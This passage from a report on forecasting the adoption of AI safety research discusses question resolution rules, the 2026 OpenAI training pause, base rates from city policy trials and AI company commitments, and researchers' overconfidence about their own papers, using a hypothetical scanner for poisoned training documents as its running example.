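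### Deciding what nobody can see

The simplest arrangement is for a single named judge to weigh the evidence and announce a result. This is quick, and one person tends to apply the rules consistently. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the developer's. In one contest about the views of leading AI researchers, the organiser told entrants to resolve any doubt about the wording by making the assumption they thought the organiser would make. One entrant put 75% on the organiser reading a key term broadly and built that estimate into the forecast. A judge who belongs to the research team also has an incentive to count a doubtful case as a success.

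A panel of three or five people reduces the influence of any one person's reading, and the question's writer can choose members who don't all have the same stake in the result. But a panel costs more than a single judge, and experts may not want to serve on a question that closes in two years. A panel also has no more information than a single judge, so adding people doesn't help if A has published nothing.

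In confidential attestation, an employee with direct knowledge tells the judge or panel whether the developer used the method, and the judge publishes the result without the details. This could greatly raise the disclosure rate, but outsiders have to trust a statement they can't read. The employee may be mistaken, or may need permission from a company that prefers to give good news. Developers may also answer only when they have adopted a method, so the team should get them to promise, before the question opens, to answer either way.

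Another solution is to replace the hidden event with a public proxy, such as a system card that mentions a check for planted documents. Almost anyone can settle such a question, but the forecast is now about what A publishes. A could satisfy the proxy by adding a sentence to the card after a token trial, or fail it by scanning every document without saying so. A proxy works best when it is hard to fake and the forecaster also estimates how often it would accompany real use.

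Finally, the judge can annul the question, so that nobody receives a score. However, annulling every case in which the truth stays hidden makes the remaining cases unrepresentative. In the earlier example, the chance of adoption was 40%. Suppose that when developers don't use a method, they confirm this 10% of the time. Of 1,000 such questions, 212 would settle as yes and 60 as no, and the judge would annul the other 728. The answer would be yes in 78% of the settled cases, so a forecaster who had correctly said 40% would look far too pessimistic.

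Annulment suits questions that can no longer be meaningfully settled. In *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power. The 32 forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, so their forecasts went unscored. It may have done so because a new administration revoked the order requiring developers to report training runs of this size that day.

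For most questions about developers, the best combination is a small panel, attestation agreed in advance, and a rule that the question settles as "no" if no evidence appears. The panel should record whether each "no" was confirmed or only reflects a lack of evidence, so that analysts can later treat the two differently.

### The pause question

A few words can change how a question settles. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) was about whether any of those companies would announce, before 2026, a pause of "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". At one point 85 forecasters together put the chance at 2.5%. Under the settlement rules, a pause of any length counts, and the question settles as no if no such pause is announced. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, repeats these rules in its copy of the question,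 *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August 2026 came too late for that deadline, but it is a useful test of the question's wording. The company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. Suppose the same question had been open then with a deadline at the end of 2026, and a judge had to settle it on this announcement alone.

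Most of the conditions are easy to check. OpenAI is one of the named companies, and it announced the pause publicly. A pause of any length counts, so two weeks is enough. OpenAI also cited safety, saying it needed time to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and security. Some readers doubted this. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports comments that outsiders could hardly tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly. That doubt doesn't affect the answer, because the rules only require the company to cite safety reasons. This makes the question easier to settle, but it also means that a pause would count even if safety were only a pretext.

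The rules refer to "all training runs above a certain size" but never specify the size. Someone arguing for yes could therefore choose a size just below that of OpenAI's largest planned run. Every run above that size was on hold, though there may have been only one. But under this reading, almost any delay to a company's largest run would count as a general pause, which is hardly what the forecasters thought they were judging.

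The case for no is stronger. OpenAI chose which runs to stop by the type of training, the purpose of the model and the security of the computers involved, and did not announce a size limit. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused "certain frontier training" and had restarted the large run on 28 August. Neither document shows that OpenAI had stopped every large run, including the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. A judge should settle the question as no, but a reasonable person could disagree, and a yes would greatly worsen the score of a forecaster who gave a low probability. A forecast of 2.5% earns a Brier score of 0.0006 if the answer is no and 0.95 if it is yes.

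A better question would set a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, and state whether postponing a run that hasn't begun counts as a pause. Outsiders can't measure the runs, so the question would also have to rely on the company's own statement that it had stopped every run above the threshold. Partial pauses would need a separate question, which might count a halt of at least two weeks to any training run for a named company's most capable model.

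Loosening the wording does not remove every problem. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts a halt to the training of specific models, so OpenAI's action would easily qualify. But OpenAI itself may not qualify as a "major tech company", which must have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Its revenue was well below that rate, at $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that 刘 cites from other media. Market capitalisation normally refers to listed companies, and OpenAI was still private, so the judge would have to decide whether a private valuation counts. The writer could have avoided this dispute by naming OpenAI.

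### Governments

Questions about government adoption are usually easier to settle because legislatures publish their laws. If the disclosure rate is 99% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, a 40% chance that a bill becomes law gives about a 39.7% chance that the question settles as yes. Forecasters can therefore focus on whether the bill will pass rather than on whether the decision will become public.

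Most of the remaining ambiguities concern dates and content. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, the law takes effect in 2027, and the first audits start in 2028. A reader could therefore answer "Will Illinois require independent audits by the end of 2027?" with yes, because the law containing the requirement will be in force, or with no, because no company will have to hire an auditor yet. The writer should specify whether the question is about enactment, the date the duty begins, or enforcement.

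Legislatures also change proposals before they pass them. California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The State Assembly's analysis describes the second bill as much narrower than the first. A forecast that California would "adopt SB 1047's approach" by 2026 could therefore be judged either right or wrong. As with a training method, the question writer can avoid this ambiguity by listing the essential provisions, such as a duty to publish a framework, and counting any law that contains them.

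The forecaster who struggled with company commitments wrote a more precise question about government. The question was whether, by the end of 2028, American law would require outside tests of certain models and forbid their release if they had reached a dangerous capability and failed further checks. The Illinois audits would not count, because the auditors check whether a company meets the law's framework requirements and do not decide whether it may release a model. The White House accord of September 2026 would not count either, because it is voluntary (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). But "American law" leaves some doubt about whether one state's law is enough.

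Governments also make some decisions in private. A public safety institute may use a research team's tool in a confidential evaluation, and a regulator may rely on the team's paper when it reviews a company's filing. These decisions are disclosed as rarely as those made inside a company, and questions about them need the same panels and attestations.

### A question for the scanner

Suppose the team publishes its method for finding planted documents on 1 March 2027. It could put the following question to forecasters that day.

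| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will developer A, B or C use the scanning method on the training data of a model that it releases by 1 March 2029? |
| Adopters | A, B and C, with any company they own or that takes over their model development. Work by a contractor counts if the developer uses the results. |
| Stage | The developer scans at least half of the web text used to train the model, deals with the flagged documents, and makes the model available to customers or the public. Trials, pledges and unreleased models do not count. |
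| Same method | Any tool that searches the text for groups of documents linking an unusual phrase to unusual behaviour, and flags them for removal or review. The code and statistical test may differ. The source of the idea does not matter. |
| Evidence | Documents published by the developer, published audit reports, statements by named staff with direct knowledge, and signed confidential statements to the panel. General references to "data filtering" and anonymous reports are not enough. The panel accepts evidence until 1 September 2029. |
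| Who decides | Three named people with no financial or personal ties to the team or the developers, by majority vote. They publish their reasons but not confidential material. |
| If nothing is known | The question settles as no, and the panel records whether each developer denied use or gave no answer. |
| Annulment | Only if all three developers stop releasing models before 1 March 2029 without having used the method. |

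The team estimates a 20% chance that at least one of the three developers uses its scanner. Suppose it guesses that public documents and named staff would reveal 30% of such uses, and that the false-positive rate is 2%. The chance that the question settles as yes is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02, or about 8%. If the developers agree in advance to answer the panel in confidence, and the team raises its guess of the disclosure rate to 60%, the chance of a yes rises to about 14%, although the chance of use is still 20%.

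The confidential answers also make a "no" resolution more informative. With public evidence alone, a "no" would leave a 15% chance that one of the developers had used the method. With the agreement, that chance would fall to 9%, and it would fall further if all three developers denied using it. The team should therefore seek the agreement before it collects any forecasts, and then publish both the 20% probability that the method is used and the 14% probability that the question resolves "yes". A funder choosing between projects needs the first figure, but only the second can be scored against the panel's result.

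## Base rates from past adoption

So far, the team has based its 20% estimate for its scanner mostly on a guess about how similar developers A, B and C are. It would be better to start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which adoption happened. If developers adopted 3 of 20 comparable methods, the team would start at 15% and then consider whether anything it knows justifies a higher or lower figure.

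### The argument and its weak points

The argument for starting from a base rate assumes that there are similar past cases (a reference class), that the forecaster knows how they turned out, and that the forecaster can't show that the present case differs from them in a way that matters. If all three assumptions hold, a forecaster who gives a probability far from the base rate is claiming knowledge they don't have.

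Every case belongs to many classes, and each class may have a different base rate. The scanner, for example, is a security method, a tool for cleaning training data, an idea from outside the company and an extra cost before training begins. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such classes the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the scanner but usually leaves only a few of them. A forecaster who sees the rates before choosing a class can also steer the estimate. For a new letter in one of the larger American cities, the base rate from the trials described earlier could be 12% (trials of new messages), 27% (all trials) or 32% (trials in larger cities).

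Forecasters who give up base rates still face this problem, because someone who says 40% on instinct is also comparing the scanner with cases they remember, and nobody can check which ones. The forecaster can at least write down two or three plausible classes before looking up any rates. If the rates all fall between 10% and 15%, the choice of class hardly matters. If they are 12% and 67%, the forecaster should find out which feature separates the two classes and whether the present case has it.

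It is also often hard to know how past cases turned out. People remember the methods that spread and forget the others, which makes the base rate look too high. Secrecy hides some adoptions, which makes it look too low. This is a serious objection to using base rates for AI developers, but a much weaker one when someone can ask the adopters directly.

Research teams dispute the third premise most readily, because they can always name something that sets their own work apart. Even a real difference may not justify a higher probability. It does if past cases that shared it were adopted more often, or if it is direct evidence about this adopter, such as an engineer's request for the code. A method's unusually strong results may meet neither condition.

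Sometimes, though, a forecaster can show that the present is different from the past. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled that year. A forecast for the end of 2025 based on the rate from the end of 2024 would have been less than half the right figure. Laws and incidents since then may have made other old rates just as misleading.

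### How the city study measured adoption

The study of American cities is a good model for measuring a base rate because it started with a full list of trials and established the outcome of each. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, ran 93 trials from its North American office between 2015 and 2019. DellaVigna and colleagues removed those that lacked a clear control group, offered money, took place outside American city governments or were otherwise unsuitable, then added three later trials. The final sample, including the failures, was 73 trials in 67 departments of 30 cities.

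The organisation had no record of what the cities did afterwards, so from March 2021 the researchers sent every department the messages from its trial and asked whether it still used them. If it did, they asked for a copy of the current version. This took a year and an average of four exchanges per department, but they got an answer for all 73 trials.

The researchers counted a change as adopted if the department used at least one of the tested versions after the trial. If a version had several parts, the department had to use at least half of those listed in the trial's plan. A department that used the new version for a while and then stopped still counted, so the measure is closer to "used on a released model" than to "still used a year later". The results held when they left out four doubtful cases.

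By this definition the cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing messages and 6 of the 52 new messages, or 20 of 73 overall. When the researchers compared trials within the same city and controlled for policy area, medium and other features, the gap in adoption rates was 60 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 55.

No other factor made nearly as large a difference to adoption. The adoption rate was 33% when a city employee who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19% when none was. It was 38% for the third of changes with the largest effects and 17% for the third with the smallest. With only 20 adoptions in total, chance could explain either difference.

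The researchers also measured how well each set of features separated adopted changes from the rest. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen adopted change gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unadopted one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The strength of the evidence alone gave 58%. Adding the features of the city and the type of wording raised this to 72%. Knowing only whether the message already existed gave 78%. The researchers tested these predictions on the same trials they used to fit them, so all three figures would probably be lower for new trials.

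### Why existing messages did so much better

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter every year has staff assigned to it, and changing the wording takes little effort. To keep sending a letter created for the trial, the department must find staff and time. Whenever a city didn't adopt a new message, it sent no version of it afterwards. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was nearly the same for emails and texts.

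The strength of the evidence seems to matter more when a method already has a route into routine use. For existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 changes with a clearly positive effect and 5 of the 11 others. For new messages, the published percentages imply that they adopted only 1 of the 23 with a clearly positive effect. These groups are small, but they suggest that good results do little for a method without such a route.

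City staff gave a similar account. The researchers asked them about 25 trials in which a city had not adopted a change despite good results, and also surveyed 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a priority. They rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful of seven options.

Adoption of the scanner may similarly depend on whether a developer already has a step in its data processing where the scanner would fit. If A's engineers already run filters over every document, adding the scanner may be a change to an existing routine. If they would have to build a new stage and find someone to maintain it, the scanner is more like a new letter. The team could find out by talking to an engineer once, and that might be more useful than spending another year improving the scanner's accuracy.

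A trial's results may matter more for its wider influence than for adoption of the tested message itself. In 22% of the trials, the city told the researchers that it had used a similar idea in another message or run further trials of its own. This was more common after trials with clearly positive results, but no more common when the original message already existed before the trial. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because it relies on what the cities chose to mention.

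### A good average and a poor ranking

Before the results were public, DellaVigna and colleagues posted a ten-minute survey on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research findings. The 118 people who answered included 67 academic researchers, 19 people from nudge units (teams that run this kind of trial) and 14 government workers. On average they predicted that cities would adopt 32% of the changes. Nudge-unit staff, who knew the work best, predicted 37%. Cities actually adopted 27%, and chance could explain the difference between that and the overall average prediction.

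The forecasters were much worse at judging which changes the cities would adopt. They expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, a fifth of the real one. Government workers expected 22 points, which was still less than half. A third of the forecasters had mentioned something like inertia when asked why cities might not adopt a change, but on average they expected the same advantage as everyone else.

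The forecasters overestimated how much adoption varied with effect size. They predicted adoption of 13% for the third of changes with the smallest effects and 49% for the third with the largest, a gap of 36 percentage points, when the actual gap was 21. Across all the factors in the survey, the sizes of the predicted and actual differences were negatively correlated. Researchers and practitioners made almost the same errors.

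Because of these errors, anyone who used the forecasts to choose among the trials would have missed many adoptions. Suppose a funder could support 21 of the 73 trials and wanted as many adoptions as possible. Choosing at random would give about 6. The forecasters thought effect size mattered most, so a funder who followed them would choose from the third with the largest effects and get about 8. Choosing the 21 trials that changed existing messages would give 14. The forecasters' average of 32% would have helped predict the total number of adoptions, but not which trials to support.

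A forecaster can therefore put some trust in an expert panel's average for a whole portfolio, and much less in its explanation of why one project will do better than another. The evidence for trusting the average comes from one study of one kind of decision, in which the panel's errors about existing and new messages partly offset each other. For a portfolio of only new messages, the panel's average of 30% would have been two and a half times the real rate.

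### Rates in other fields

DellaVigna and colleagues found six earlier studies that measured real adoption: Cho and Rust (2010), Atkin and colleagues (2017), Kremer and colleagues (2019), Bloom and colleagues (2020), Hjort and colleagues (2021), and a study of China by Wang and Yang that later appeared as *Policy Experimentation in China* (2025). The table lists these and the city study from lowest to highest adoption rate.

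| Study | Who could adopt | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Rust | 10 sites of an American car rental firm | Varying the rental price with the age of the car | 0% |
| Atkin and colleagues | 132 football makers in Pakistan | Making more than 1,000 balls with a more efficient method | 14% |
| Kremer and colleagues | 41 organisations with American development grants | Expanding the tested product or service to more than a million people | 24% |
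| DellaVigna and colleagues | 67 departments in 30 American cities | Using a tested message after the trial | 27% |
| Hjort and colleagues | 1,465 municipalities in Brazil | Using a tax reminder letter a year later | 36% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 28 textile plants in India | Share of 38 management practices in use nine years after consultants introduced them | 46% |
| Wang and Yang | 98 central ministries and commissions in China | National roll-out of a policy after regional trials (633 policies) | 54% |

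An average of these seven rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Atkin and colleagues offered one method to many firms, and 14% of the firms adopted it. That rate is closest to the chance that developer A will use the scanner. Kremer and colleagues followed 41 innovations, and 24% of them reached a million people by any route. That rate is closer to the chance that anybody will use the scanner widely. A method can easily have a low adoption rate among firms and still have a high chance of wide use, since one adopter in ten may be enough.

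The Chinese figure covers policies that were already official pilots, and so were much further along than a proposal from outside government. Wang and Yang found that most pilots took place in favourably selected areas, where local politicians made efforts that they didn't repeat when the policy went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for this. Some of the policies in the 54% may therefore have looked better in their trials than they were.

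DellaVigna and colleagues found that development grant innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, although existing networks may also have been cheaper. This agrees with the result for existing messages. In *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, Kremer and Thomas report that the returns on such portfolios seem to come mainly from a handful of innovations that reach very many people. A funder who multiplies the adoption rate by the benefit of a typical project could therefore badly underestimate the portfolio's value.

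Some official bodies track how often their policy recommendations are adopted. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported in recent years that agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. An outside research group should expect a much lower rate, because the GAO has a legal right to examine the agencies, can discuss draft recommendations with the officials who would carry them out, and reports to the legislature that funds the agencies.

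Parliamentary committees and public inquiries may have records too, but a forecaster should check whether they count recommendations the government accepted or ones it carried out. A government that accepts a recommendation has only stated an intention. Suppose it accepts 60% of a committee's recommendations and carries out half of those. The base rate for carrying them out is then 30%. Such records also count large and small recommendations equally, so a government can reach a high rate by carrying out the easy ones.

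### Promises by AI companies

The most detailed count of adoption by AI companies covers their voluntary commitments to the White House. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence on each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

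The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. A forecaster who gave all 16 companies a 53% chance of meeting each item would have been right on average but would have missed the differences between companies.

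The type of action mattered at least as much. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, met the item on sharing information with the government, and only Anthropic had a documented programme to detect threats from its own staff. Securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives this average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% is consistent with its scores for individual companies.

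The 53% is too low as an estimate of what companies did, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect their weights. But the figure is too high in other ways. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum simply because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium. Companies that make no images, video or audio got full credit for watermarking them. Some promises, such as "advancing AI safety research", were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Some companies may also have done these things before they promised to.

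The 60% rate for the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework also combines Chinese and other companies, whose rates differ widely. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), while the rate for the other 17 companies is 71%. Three companies are too few to establish a separate rate for China, but their record suggests that 60% is too high for a Chinese developer.

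Both studies cover actions that companies had publicly agreed to take. Nobody at A, B or C has promised to use the scanner, so its chance of adoption should be well below 53% or 60% unless the team has strong evidence of interest.

### What developers do without a promise

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined practice more directly by reviewing the documentation for ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Among organisations that released a new model in 2025, it selected the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The review covered each organisation's most popular new model and recorded whether the documentation mentioned each of five kinds of safeguard.

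Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of whether users could modify the model to make it harmful. None mentioned training the model to resist such changes, releasing it in stages or tracing modified copies. Together, these five safeguards were mentioned 7 times out of a possible 50, or 14%. The paper warns that developers may have used safeguards that the documents don't mention.

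The 60% rate for data selection is weak evidence about whether developers will adopt the scanner, although both concern the contents of training data. The rate covers a whole family of practices, and anything from one sentence to a dedicated section counted as a mention. Some of the descriptions were about data for later safety training, rather than the much larger collections that the scanner would search. If six of ten developers each use one of thirty published filtering methods, the average method has only a 2% chance of being used by any given developer. Researchers who want to know whether a developer will use their own method need a reference class of individual methods.

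The choice of technical field can change the rate just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist, as almost ubiquitous in the most advanced models. It says that developers' products have so far made little use of interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has a certain property). A single adoption rate for "AI safety techniques" would therefore not describe any of the three well. Adversarial training may have spread partly because it fits into the training that developers already do, though it also had years of results behind it.

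### Listing the failures too

To get a useful base rate, a forecaster has to choose past cases by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they were adopted. Most people begin with the successes, such as adversarial training or the frontier safety frameworks. A reference class built this way will have a base rate near 100%, because people remember these examples for having been adopted.

For the scanner, the rule might be to include every method for protecting training data that an outside team published at one of four named conferences between March 2023 and February 2025. When the scanner's paper is published in March 2027, each of these methods will have had the full 24 months to be adopted. Methods published later must be left out, even if a developer has already adopted them, because otherwise the class would include recent successes but omit recent papers that nobody has used yet.

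The stage of adoption and the number of comparable developers must match the team's own question, so a trial at a small start-up does not count as a success. Two people should then judge the outcomes separately, since Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed about one item in four even with written criteria.

Even a careful list of past cases can leave out projects that were abandoned early. The Behavioural Insights Team's records include another 27 trials that it began with cities but abandoned because of practical or bureaucratic obstacles. If the cities adopted none of those changes, the rate for all the trials that began is 20 out of 100, or 20%, rather than 27%. The 20% is the better base rate for somebody deciding whether to start such a trial. An equivalent rate for AI research would have to include projects that never led to a paper, which are very difficult to find. The rate for published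 methods is therefore too high for a funder deciding whether to support a project that has not begun.

Methods whose outcome is unknown need to stay on the list, because dropping them would distort the rate, as annulling questions does. The team can ask the developers in confidence, following the city study's example, or count every unknown as a "no" and then correct for the disclosure rate.

### Combining a broad class with a narrow one

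Suppose the team finds 12 methods that fit its rule, and staff at the three developers tell it in confidence that one of the 12 reached a released model within 24 months. The rate for close cases is then 1 in 12, or about 8%. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single adoption. A second adoption would have doubled the rate, and without the first the rate would have been zero, though the team would hardly have concluded that adoption was impossible.

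The team also has a broad class with a rate of 25%, made up of research outputs of all kinds offered to many kinds of organisation. This figure is illustrative, like the others in the invented case, though it is close to the rates for the city trials (27%) and the development grants (24%). A simple formula combines the two:

combined rate = (weight × broad rate + adoptions in close cases) / (weight + number of close cases)

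The weight is the number of close cases that the broad rate is worth. If the team sets it at 8, the broad rate counts as 8 imaginary cases with 2 adoptions (8 × 0.25). Adding the 12 real cases with 1 adoption gives

(2 + 1) / (8 + 12) = 3/20 = 15%

The result lies between 8% and 25% and is nearer the rate for close cases, because there are 12 close cases and the broad rate has a weight of 8. If the team later had 40 close cases with 4 adoptions, the result would be 6/48, or 12.5%, and the broad rate would matter much less. With no close cases, the result would be 25%. The formula is the standard way to update a beta distribution, a curve that describes uncertainty about a rate.

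The weight is a judgement, but not an arbitrary one. It depends on how much the true rates of different narrow classes vary around the broad rate. If they are all near 25%, the broad rate is a good guide to each of them and deserves a high weight. If they vary widely, it deserves a low one. In the mathematics behind the formula,

weight = broad rate × (1 − broad rate) / variance of the narrow rates − 1

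where the variance is the average squared distance of the narrow rates from the broad one. A weight of 8 corresponds to narrow rates that typically differ from 25% by about 14 percentage points. The city trials suggest that this may be too little variation. Treating existing and new messages as two narrow classes, with rates of 67% and 12%, gives a variance of 0.062 and a weight of only about 2. With that weight, the scanner's rate would be (0.5 + 1) / 14, or 11%. With a weight of 20 it would be 6/32, or 19%. The team could reasonably give 15% and mention that plausible weights lead to anything from 11% to 19%.

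Secrecy could affect the estimate more than the choice of weight does. Suppose the developers had refused to answer, and the one adoption among the 12 close cases came from public documents. With a disclosure rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the estimated adoption rate among those cases would be (0.083 − 0.02) / 0.28, or 23%, which is 2.7 adoptions out of 12. The combined rate would then be 4.7/20, or about 24%. This figure is also much less reliable, because the correction more than triples any sampling error. The team should put more effort into getting honest answers about the 12 cases than into refining the weight.

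The formula also assumes that the 12 outcomes are independent, which they may not be. If all three developers stopped adding steps to their data processing in 2024 because they were short of computing power, that shortage could explain most of the 11 failures. The 12 outcomes would then provide less evidence than 12 independent ones, and the combined rate should be closer to 25%. The team can check for common causes by asking the developers why they turned the methods down.

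The 15% is the chance that at least one of A, B and C uses the scanner on a released model within 24 months, before the team considers any evidence about its own case. The team can then update the figure as before. A request for the code from an engineer at A, which raised the original 20% to 33%, would raise 15% to 26%.

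## Why researchers overestimate interest in their own work

The base rate for the scanner is 15%, but suppose the team's lead author puts the chance that A, B or C will use it at 50%. Her colleagues have reason to take her estimate seriously, because she has worked on planted documents for two years and has talked to engineers at all three developers. But they can't accept it as it stands, because researchers often give high estimates for reasons that have little to do with whether a developer will use the work.

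### Four explanations for a high estimate

The lead author may think the scanner catches more planted documents than it does. She may be right about the scanner but wrong about the developers, who may have more urgent problems or a filter that already works well enough. She may have heard mostly from people who liked the idea. Or she may privately put the chance of adoption at 20% but say 50% because she is applying for a grant.

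All of these explanations would produce the same number, and several may be true at once. To tell them apart, the team needs evidence that would look different under each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| She overrates the scanner's quality | She also overpredicts its score in a test that another team runs on documents she has never seen. |
| She overrates the developers' need | She predicts the test score correctly, but far fewer data engineers than she expects list planted documents among their most urgent problems. |
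| She has heard mostly from the interested | Her estimate falls once she counts everybody she contacted, including those who never replied. |
| She is trying to win funding | She gives a lower figure in confidence, when no grant depends on it. |

Suppose a researcher wrote to 40 engineers about her work and 8 replied, 6 of them with enthusiasm. That is 75% of the replies but only 15% of the people she contacted. Some of the other 32 may never have opened the email, so their silence doesn't prove a lack of interest. But if she remembers only the replies, she'll start from 75% instead of 15%. Even after an enthusiastic reply, several stages remain before the work is used on a released model.

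The cause of an overestimate matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A tougher accuracy test won't help a researcher who misjudges what developers need, and a promise of confidentiality won't change the estimate of someone who sincerely believes the chance of adoption is 50%.

### What authors predicted at NeurIPS

Conferences are convenient for measuring authors' optimism, because reviewers decide on every paper within a few months. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2021. Shortly after the deadline, authors estimated the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. The question gave them the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. The survey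 drew 9,907 answers about 6,278 of the 9,034 papers submitted.

The median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, but NeurIPS accepted only 25.8% of the papers. About half of the estimates were 75% or higher, and more than one in twenty were 100%. Men had a mean Brier score of 0.40 and women 0.44, where lower is better. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, or the roughly 0.20 for always answering 21%, the figure given in the question. Seniority helped only a little. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee other reviewers still averaged 0.33.

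Authors' forecasts of up to 35% matched the actual acceptance rates quite well, but higher forecasts were unrelated to the outcome. A paper given a 90% chance by its author was no more likely to be accepted than one given 50%.

A wish to win funding probably doesn't explain this gap. Rastogi and colleagues promised authors that reviewers and co-authors would not see their answers and that the answers would not affect any decision. They acknowledge, though, that anyone who feared a leak still had a reason to exaggerate. The survey can't show whether authors overrated their papers, misjudged what reviewers wanted or listened mainly to encouraging colleagues. The response rate was also only about 27%, and optimists may have been more willing to reply.

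Part of the problem is that nobody could judge the papers very reliably. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed 32% of the time about which made the greater contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Two independent committees reviewing the same sample of papers disagreed on 23% of them. With this much chance in the process, few authors could have had good grounds for giving a paper a 90% chance of acceptance.

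### Good rankings, poor levels

An author who overrates all her papers by the same amount can still put them in the right order. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether authors order their papers correctly at ICML, another of the main AI conferences. People with several submissions were asked to rank them by quality, and 1,342 did. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest, so the rankings gave some information about acceptance, but not much. For 42% of the authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as high in initial review as the highest-ranked one.

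Authors were fairly realistic about the chance of such a reversal. Their average survey answer was 37%, which is less than 6 percentage points too low. The typical NeurIPS author had overestimated their chance of acceptance by more than 40 points. These were different people answering different questions, but the contrast suggests that researchers are much better at comparing their own projects than at predicting how others will receive any one of them.

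The rankings also made the reviews more accurate. Su and colleagues took one reviewer's score for each paper and changed those scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. For example, if reviewers gave a 4 to the paper an author ranked second and a 7 to the one she ranked third, both became 5.5. The adjusted scores predicted the remaining reviewers' scores with about 21% less squared error than the original scores did.

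A follow-up study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), measured outcomes a little closer to adoption. It counted citations of 1,527 of the papers over 16 months. Papers that authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. The authors' rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Accepted papers with public code had a similar gap (755 against 347) in GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project.

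A few very popular papers account for much of the difference in citations between the papers that authors ranked highest and lowest. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for the highest-ranked and 6 for the lowest-ranked. An author's ranking may therefore be quite useful to a funder hoping to back a rare success, but much less useful for predicting what will happen to an ordinary method. Citing a paper or giving it a star takes almost no effort, so neither counts as adoption.

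### Inventors and circus performers

Selling an invention resembles getting research adopted, since an invention succeeds only if somebody pays for it. In Canada, inventors could pay the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo for an expert assessment. An analyst typically spent five to seven hours on an idea, rated it on 37 points such as profitability and development risk, and agreed on an overall grade from A to E with colleagues. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, traced what happened to 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993. Only 60 (11%) earned any revenue from sales. The analysts had advised inventors to stop work on 411 of the ideas, and 15 of those (4%) reached the market.

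*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money on their projects after being advised to quit, and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice. Past spending also mattered, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 spent another $10,000. Inventors' overconfidence in their own judgement had no effect on whether they continued.

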